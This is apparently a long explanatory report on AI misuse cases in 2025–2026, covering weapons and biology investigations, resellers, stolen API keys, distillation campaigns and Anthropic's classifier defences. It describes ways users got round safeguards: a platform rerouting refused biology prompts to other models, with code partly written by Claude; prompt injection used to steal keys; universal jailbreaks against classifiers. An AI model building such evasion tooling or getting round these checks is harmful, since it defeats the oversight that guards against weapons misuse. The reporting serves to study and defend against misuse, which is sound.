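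Hierarchical summarisation reads an account's sessions together, so it should help when an actor splits a project across sessions. It should have worked well on the Russian freelancers, who seem to have kept the drone work in one account. It helps less against someone who spreads the work over 16 organisations, and it also helped less against GTG-1002, which used many accounts. Anthropic says it found the Yemeni, drone, torpedo and air-defence cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not say what prompted those investigations or whether account summaries helped.

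Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much either, as users who falsely claimed to be security testers showed in 2025. The anti-torpedo user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector.

### The weapons classifiers

After finding these cases, Anthropic introduced new classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. In its study, the Frontier Red Team says the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the same engineering skills have civilian uses, but argues that imperfect protection is better than doing nothing about the risk.

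Anthropic has not published how many weapons projects the classifiers catch or how many drone hobbyists they block. It also hasn't said whether the classifiers judge each request alone or consider earlier sessions. If they judge each request alone, they should work best against people who name the weapon, which the Yemeni cell had already learned not to do.

It is also unclear whether the classifiers address surveillance. The study's opening summary implies that they do, but the study later describes them only as a response to weapons work, and so does the threat report.

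### What the bans left in place

The bans did not affect Lakana 360, which runs on the Malian agency's own machines, or the Yemeni cell's simulation toolkit, which runs offline. The cell can keep using the toolkit to test its existing software, but it needs programmers or another model to write new code.

The air-defence researcher was already running a model on an internal network and had connected the program to it. Klein told Axios that Anthropic has seen other actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

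The Frontier Red Team's tests suggest that spies would lose less capability than drone engineers would by switching from Claude to Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights. When models guessed where people lived from their tweets, the typical error was about 20 km for the best Claude model and 26 km for Kimi K3. The models also wrote software to guide a drone into a vehicle. In simulated flights, Opus 5's software hit the target on 20% of launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6%. The relative gap was smaller when the drone had to drop a load on a slow-moving target, with success rates of 76% for Opus 5 and 53% for Kimi K3.

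Real weapons teams may do better than these figures suggest, because the models had no human help, no library of complete solutions and no real hardware to test on. The weapons cases did not involve Anthropic's strongest models, but the drone results make that less reassuring, because Opus 5 outperformed both Mythos models at guiding the drone to its target.

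## Research on viruses and toxins, 2026

A biologist's work can stay ambiguous however much of it an investigator reads, unlike a rocket project or a file on a dissident, whose purpose is usually clear once the investigator has seen all of it. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon, is the active ingredient of Botox. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of a snake venom. Such work is dual use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

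The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. It wrote that it does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat. It worried that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely bypassed its access controls to do research that could also help a weapons programme.

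### A platform for virologists

The chikungunya grant application that the biology classifier blocked in May 2026 proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The scientists wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. Chikungunya causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and it has no licensed treatment. Because the virus circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

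Anthropic accepted that similar research could lead to better vaccines, but it was worried by the plan to do the work at a military institute, even though the researchers appeared to be civilians. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein as saying that Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Armies also study mosquito-borne diseases because their soldiers catch them, so the military setting is a reason to investigate but weak evidence that anyone intended to make a weapon.

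The blocks worked, so Claude gave no help with the application. Many customers of the hidden-access platform exposed by the investigation were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Refusals annoyed these customers, so the platform's developer built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. But the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

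The developer then changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added an automatic test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject no longer reached it. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers or other output from the chikungunya research, so Anthropic concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

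Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers robustly guard the areas they were designed for. That is true of the original application, but less true of the later editing. If the fallback works, it also makes misuse harder for Anthropic to detect, because the most worrying requests go to another company and Anthropic loses the kind of warning that started its investigation.

### Avian influenza on weaker models

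Also in May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. About half of confirmed human cases are fatal, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people. Research on how that might change could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one or lead to a laboratory accident.

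The researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, but reached Claude from an unsupported region through rented American servers, using a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. The plan included genetic changes associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Anthropic thought the plan was at a very early stage, but data labels suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

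The researcher did all of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced this choice. It does not report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was refused, so price or habit could also explain it. But when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku, the smallest line, rather than to a newer Sonnet. Someone who only wanted a better research assistant would have had little reason to do that.

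Over several weeks and thousands of messages, Claude helped the researcher with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis, choosing experiments and writing. Anthropic describes this help as mainly clerical and judges that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. Given the models' limits, it is plausible that the researcher benefited only a little, but designing a study is not clerical work. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone compared Claude's suggestions with what the researcher could have done alone.

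Blocking did not stop the researcher from getting help, because the weaker models had weaker safeguards. But if Anthropic is right about why the researcher chose those models, blocking did reduce the quality of that help.

### A grant application in about an hour

Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. They have roughly 200 genes, many of which disable the host's immune system. A reseller's customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on these genes at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The application described high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses.

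Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. It supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, doses, statistical plans and fallback plans. The classifiers did not block any of this, because the stated aim was to understand how removing a gene weakens the virus. Anthropic considers the resulting knowledge equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen what the gene does.

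This is the clearest example of Claude doing a scientist's intellectual work rather than editing it. It is hard to say how much difference Claude made. A laboratory with the facilities and staff for such experiments could presumably have written its own application, and Anthropic does not report what experts thought of the draft or whether it won funding.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all five cases. The orthopoxvirus scientist shared an account with the reseller's other customers, and together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The ban would also have cut off those customers, who may have been using Claude for something different.

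### Venoms and toxins

The last two cases concern substances that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules from several groups of animals, and then to build software that designed improved versions. The programme's stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis, and some of these molecules were derived from toxins under international export controls.

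Anthropic had other reasons for concern. The work belonged to a state-supported programme, and international assessments of the country's compliance had raised concerns about that class of toxins and about the use of AI to turn them into weapons. The researcher also cited articles about the dual-use risks of protein design, but this is weak evidence of bad intent, because a responsible scientist should read about those risks too.

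The other researcher used Claude to redesign toxins by computer for a national research programme. The work also included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a research priority because of its epidemic potential. The researcher also had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague.

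That instruction is suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't know why the researcher gave it. The researcher might have been hiding a weapons project or protecting unpublished results from competitors. The vagueness was meant for the reports' readers, since Claude had evidently seen enough for Anthropic to identify the missing details. Anthropic cites the case as an example of how researchers can accidentally reveal secrets that governments would find useful.

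Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 under its regional rules, and published no estimate of how much Claude had helped them.

### A classifier built for novices

Anthropic designed the biology classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The venom and toxin researchers were experts working on new molecules, so the classifier let most of their work through.

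The design made sense for older models. In 2025, Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. A beginner looking for an established recipe was the more realistic risk. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier detects a request it is meant to stop, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these switches in its tests. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

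All five cases fall within those subjects, so Fable 5 would probably have passed most of the work to Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. The switch keeps Anthropic's best biological capabilities away from unknown users, but Opus 5 can still do a good deal of a scientist's planning.

### The case for trusted access

Anthropic concludes that "the only safe way" to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

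1. The newest models can help expert scientists with difficult work, so they could also help a weapons programme.
2. Much of the knowledge involved is useful for both medicine and weapons.
3. In highly technical work, requests do not reliably reveal what the user intends.
4. A classifier therefore cannot allow all the beneficial work while stopping the harmful work.
5. Information about a user's account and institution, together with stored conversations, can help establish who is legitimate and detect misuse.

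The five cases add little to the evidence on capability. Anthropic's more informative tests showed that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. None of the five cases involved Fable. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* noted that scientists had used AI to design working viruses around the time Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards, so the concern is not limited to Claude.

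The cases are much better evidence that requests do not reveal intent. Anthropic read the conversations and investigated the accounts, but still could not tell what the scientists intended. A classifier with less information is unlikely to do better. Seven months before the report, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) had reached a similar view of filters in *Know Your Scientist*, for a different reason. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict the function of a biological design, so a filter may miss a dangerous design even if the user is completely open about it.

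A classifier therefore has to be either too strict or too lenient in the disputed areas. The August update does not contradict this. Better training can unblock a lot of harmless use, but most of that improvement was outside professional research.

The hardest step is deciding who is legitimate. Feldman and colleagues propose a three-tier system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, and its first tier relies on research institutions to vouch for people. This would stop someone who is pretending to be a biologist. But the people in Anthropic's cases appear to be real scientists at real institutions, and a military institute would presumably vouch for its own virologists.

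Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, to show that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Those scientists would have passed an honest check of their identity, qualifications and personal intentions. A trusted access programme would also have to judge the institution and the government behind it, and keep watching what people did after it admitted them.

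### Whom to exclude

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant defence secretary responsible for defence against biological weapons, told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons. He said companies must deny researchers in those countries access to such capable models. He wants to limit AI tools with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers.

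Such a policy would exclude many people whose work is harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its regional rules already bar these scientists. The findings suggest that the rules, where they work, mostly stop legitimate research to prevent a smaller amount that might be dangerous.

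Weber also called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic itself doesn't claim that any of the scientists were developing weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the findings supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to build pathogens. Their experience makes their concern worth taking seriously. Both reviewed the report before publication, but Volz does not report that they saw the conversations or knew who the scientists were.

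Anthropic's secrecy protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents other biologists from disputing its interpretation. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media were repeating claims nobody could verify. The user is not an expert, but the complaint is fair for these cases. An outside virologist who knew the institute and the project might recognise routine vaccine research, or see a danger that Anthropic had missed.

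The restrictions also burden scientists in countries where Anthropic does offer Claude. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models while it worked with the US government to set up an access programme for Mythos. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for scientists doing beneficial work. Institutions need a service agreement with OpenAI to qualify, which excludes independent researchers and probably many small laboratories.

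In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), biosecurity specialist Guerra also supports tiered access, but for the datasets most useful for misuse. Guerra is more concerned about open biological tools and data. Axios cautions that restricting what is public could slow scientific progress.

Others object to leaving the decision to companies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the country was relying on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction, Common Dreams reported. Government involvement in the Mythos programme partly addresses his complaint, but it does not require other companies to follow the same rules.

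That gap matters because blocked users can go elsewhere. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay from June 2026, argues that imagined catastrophes do not justify restrictions without careful study. Its author also expects that, because of Chinese models, any such regulations would achieve only a delay of less than a year. The chikungunya platform supports part of this objection, since its developer had already found more permissive models for the requests Claude refused. Anthropic does not say how well those models answered, so the case shows that the scientists had an alternative but not that it worked as well as Claude would have.

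## Stolen keys, resellers and the copying of Claude, 2026

Users whom Anthropic blocks can switch to another company's model, as the virologists' platform did for sensitive requests, but many work to regain access to Claude. They first have to hide their location with a VPN or a residential proxy. The proxy often works better because it sends traffic through a household's internet connection.

They also need an account. Fraudsters open accounts in bulk with false identities, disposable email addresses and fake or stolen payment cards. In February 2026, Anthropic said fraudsters most often exploited its sign-up routes for students, security researchers and start-ups.

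Excluded users can avoid this work by paying a reseller, which runs the accounts and passes its customers' requests to Claude. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. They spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that offer Claude, so no single ban shuts them down.

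Customers also take a risk, because a reseller can read everything that passes through its accounts. Anthropic says many resellers save the conversations without asking. Some sell them to AI companies as training material.

### What a stolen key is worth

Resellers increasingly rely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Most often, the customers accidentally expose the keys in public code, phone apps, websites or chatbots, which criminals constantly search.

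Other criminals steal keys from people's computers. One set up websites that offered discounted access to several AI models and persuaded visitors to install what looked like Claude Code or a similar tool. The program collected their passwords, keys and login sessions. It also stayed on the computer, so if a victim replaced a stolen key, the criminal received the new one.

Anthropic describes three benefits of a stolen key, which it calls loot, compute and cover:

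- **Loot:** the thief can sell the key in an established market.
- **Compute:** the thief can run attacks at the owner's expense. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched their work to victims' keys once they had found them.
- **Cover:** the activity appears under the owner's name. The French hacktivist's software rotated through stolen keys and mixed its requests with the owners' normal traffic.

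A stolen key gives an attacker cover that is especially awkward for Anthropic's investigators, because the key belongs to a real customer with a real history. Banning the account would punish the victim. The owner may notice the theft first, from an unexpectedly large bill, but a big company might not notice a modest increase for weeks.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it claimed was discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic advises people to buy access only through authorised channels, which is sensible but doesn't help people in countries where there are none.

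### Thirty AI companies in four days

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, broke into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from it through extortion or a sale.

It then turned to the AI industry, using prompt injection to extract the keys held in an AI supplier's automated testing system, including keys to several companies' models. It used them to continue attacking the supplier and to attack unrelated targets. In a later campaign, it attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one method with small changes.

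The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says they all failed and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 30 companies lost keys or data, so the campaign may have done considerable damage even though it failed in its main goal.

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected testers. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, the group's members look for information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel, and they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They apparently guessed its web address from the way Anthropic had named other models.

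According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the basic claim of access credible. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

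In September, Anthropic reported no misuse of any Mythos model and no attempts to copy one. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report, since the group reportedly did nothing harmful with the model. But the incident suggests that GTG-50020 was right to seek access through other companies. Suppliers and evaluators may have early access to a model, and Anthropic can't protect their systems as closely as its own.

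### How distillation works

AI companies also use resellers and fake accounts, in their case to copy Claude. The underlying method, distillation, is an ordinary way to train a model:

1. A developer gives a large set of questions or tasks to a capable model, the "teacher".
2. The developer records its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. The developer trains a smaller or weaker model, the "student", to produce similar ones.

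Companies regularly distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, and the developer can use those grades to train the student further.

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. Legitimate distillation uses the same training method, so the two differ in whether the copied model's owner has agreed and how the developer got the model's answers.

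A single request doesn't show whether the sender is trying to copy Claude. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, they are probably collecting training data.

### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

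In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) between Claude and the three accused Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects.

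Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with high confidence by comparing network addresses and examining metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. The evidence led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

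By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures, on the assumption that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
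| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) gives the total as about 190 million exchanges. This is a poor measure of how fast copying grew after February, because Anthropic did not say what period its earlier total covered and had since improved its detection. The exchanges also served different purposes. Alibaba used Claude for its own AI research as well as for training data, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to grade answers and clean up material it had already collected.

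Anthropic had already given a much lower figure for Alibaba. In a letter to the Senate banking committee on 10 June, it reported 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). If that count was complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million more exchanges in the following eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. This is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and it would mean that the campaign grew after Anthropic reported it to the Senate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have discovered later that more of the spring traffic came from Alibaba.

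When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 151 million exchanges it blocked.

The other two companies relied more on resellers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also have been reselling popular models for profit.

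### Customers who were using Claude without knowing it

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

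Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used its models through programming tools. Xiaomi's customers did get answers from Xiaomi's model, but the company saved their conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to collect more conversations. Its main evidence is that most of the copying began when the trial was about to end.

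The customers lost control of whatever they had typed. Xiaomi's requests contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Other requests were more sensitive:

- A Moonshot user, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from a system covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.
- An engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company gave Moonshot internal code and working passwords or keys from several companies.
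- A DeepSeek user revealed working login details for a Russian government database while handling data for an agency tied to the defence ministry.
- Engineers used DeepSeek to build a Chinese police system that compared people's movements with police records.

These customers had chosen a Chinese or Russian-accessible service and had no reason to expect an American company to receive their data. Anthropic criticises the labs for exposing it, rightly if its account is correct. But Anthropic's investigators also learned a good deal from the data and the company published descriptions of it, which the customers had not agreed to either.

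Forwarding also makes misuse harder to find, because a surveillance officer's request may reach Anthropic through the same fake account as requests from students and programmers. If Anthropic bans the account, the lab can send the officer's next request through another account or answer it with its own model.

The allegation worried the Chinese authorities. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the country's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan wrote that the regulator had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named but concentrated on these two. Officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). The officials feared that military, police and company data had reached the United States.

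As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented publicly. The investigation shows that Chinese officials took seriously the possibility that Anthropic is right, but it doesn't confirm it. Officials can also examine the companies' own records, which Anthropic can't.

### Defences against copying

Anthropic looks for groups of related accounts and tries to identify the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all the accounts together. Banning accounts one by one works badly against a network that replaces them.

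Counting each account's requests doesn't work well either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent roughly 860 requests a day through each account, which might stand out. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came to fewer than six a day per account. An ordinary office worker could send more than that, so Anthropic has to look for what the accounts have in common.

Anthropic also has classifiers that detect attempts to extract training data, which it strengthened when it launched Fable 5. When it is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

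Other defences make Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now shows a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text, which is valuable training material. Anthropic encrypts the full version and, since Fable 5.1, has limited how new API accounts can change the conversation around it. The summaries have a small drawback for honest users, who also see less of how Claude reached an answer.

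There is some evidence that strong safeguards deter copying of the model they protect, although copiers may turn to other models. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those were less well protected.

If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can ask for proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. These checks should make it more expensive to run thousands of fake accounts. They are less useful against a stolen key, because its owner may pass the check while the thief keeps using it.

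Determined criminals can also defeat identity checks. GTG-50020 had automated getting fake accounts verified at online exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked real people into completing genuine checks, then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has defeated its own checks this way, but the same business could supply resellers with verified accounts.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends a more secretive defence, in which AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A company that trains on the altered answers would get a worse model and might not know why. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and, unlike a banned customer, would not know to complain.

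### Theft, or competition

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's industry research institute, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is not a neutral observer, since Anthropic later named SenseTime as well.

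On 9 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to its own technological efforts and to openness, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations, Sputnik reported. She spoke a day before Anthropic published its allegations about forwarded customer data.

The sharpest argument has been over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and officials said it had copied Fable 5. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had become public only on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. He concluded sarcastically that Moonshot had trained a new model in "JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

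Xian's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but the company could still have used some in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter than the rest. The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's detailed account offers little support for this. In it, Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

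The agencies' advisory has another problem with dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. They published no underlying evidence to resolve this, so their advisory gives Anthropic's claims official support but adds little that outsiders can check.

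Critics also question whether copying a model's answers is theft. AI experts quoted by Shen called the accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. On this view, Anthropic has a commercial dispute with rivals who broke its terms of service. Lichtenberg (2026), a business editor at Fortune, described the February allegations as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

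Anthropic argues that copying is a security threat because models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and foreign governments could use such models for hacking, propaganda and surveillance. It also says copying helps Chinese companies narrow the lead that American limits on chip exports are meant to protect. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could improve a model's dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. It did not publish the size of the effect with that claim.

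The point about safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because distillation doesn't remove protections that a model would otherwise have had. A company that trains a model without any copying also has to build its own safeguards. Distillation can give a company a capable model sooner and for less money. How serious a threat that is depends on how much distillation contributed, and the two sides disagree about that. The American agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while some of the researchers in Shen's article credit K3's technical innovations.

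Anthropic's complaint about fraud doesn't depend on whether anyone may freely train on a model's output. Using stolen cards and keys to get that output harms their owners, and Moonshot's customers had a right to know which company was reading their requests.

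## Blocking requests and verifying users, 2025 to 2026

A ban can't undo what an actor has already done, and the actor may return. The extortionist active in summer 2025 had already targeted 17 organisations when Anthropic closed the accounts, and the operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of a ban. During 2026 Anthropic put more effort into blocking harmful requests as they arrive and checking who sends them.

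Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests as a first layer of defence. In the 2025 and 2026 cases, users who persisted or disguised their intent well often got past these refusals. Separate classifiers therefore check conversations in real time and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic also monitors past conversations for misuse the classifiers missed, and its access rules keep most people from using the most dangerous abilities.

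### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic described its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The "constitution" is a written list of what users may and may not get. A language model uses the list to produce many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

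One classifier checked the user's request and a second checked Claude's answer as it was generated. The system refused 0.38% of real customers' requests and added 23% to the cost of running the model, which limited its use. The second classifier also had no access to the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so that stage can flag exchanges more readily.

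In the final version, the first stage is a probe. While a language model writes, it produces internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated the numbers. Training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word doesn't set off the probe. If the running score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

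Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it affect the answers. The probe sent 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of requests would have been wrongly refused.

Paid testers also attacked each version, trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

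| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for the test | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is large and clear. The gain in security is less certain, because the attackers made fewer attempts on the final version. If it were exactly as easy to bypass as the two-stage version without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up one serious bypass or none about half the time. Even the older design would do as well by luck about 12% of the time. (Both estimates assume that the attackers were equally skilled throughout.)

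The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement, because the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The version without a probe refused fewer requests than the final one. The probe on its own was more likely than the text classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, which is a weakness in a system that screens requests about biology.

Nobody in the paid test got the final version to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Experts working outside the test did find a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that achieves this, for the version without a probe, but it took substantial effort and automated tools. Bypasses can also make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 32% and 49% respectively, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that do less damage. None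 of these tests covered hacking, where honest and criminal requests overlap much more.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. If one is triggered, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at first. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

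For hacking, Anthropic trained the classifiers to distinguish four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
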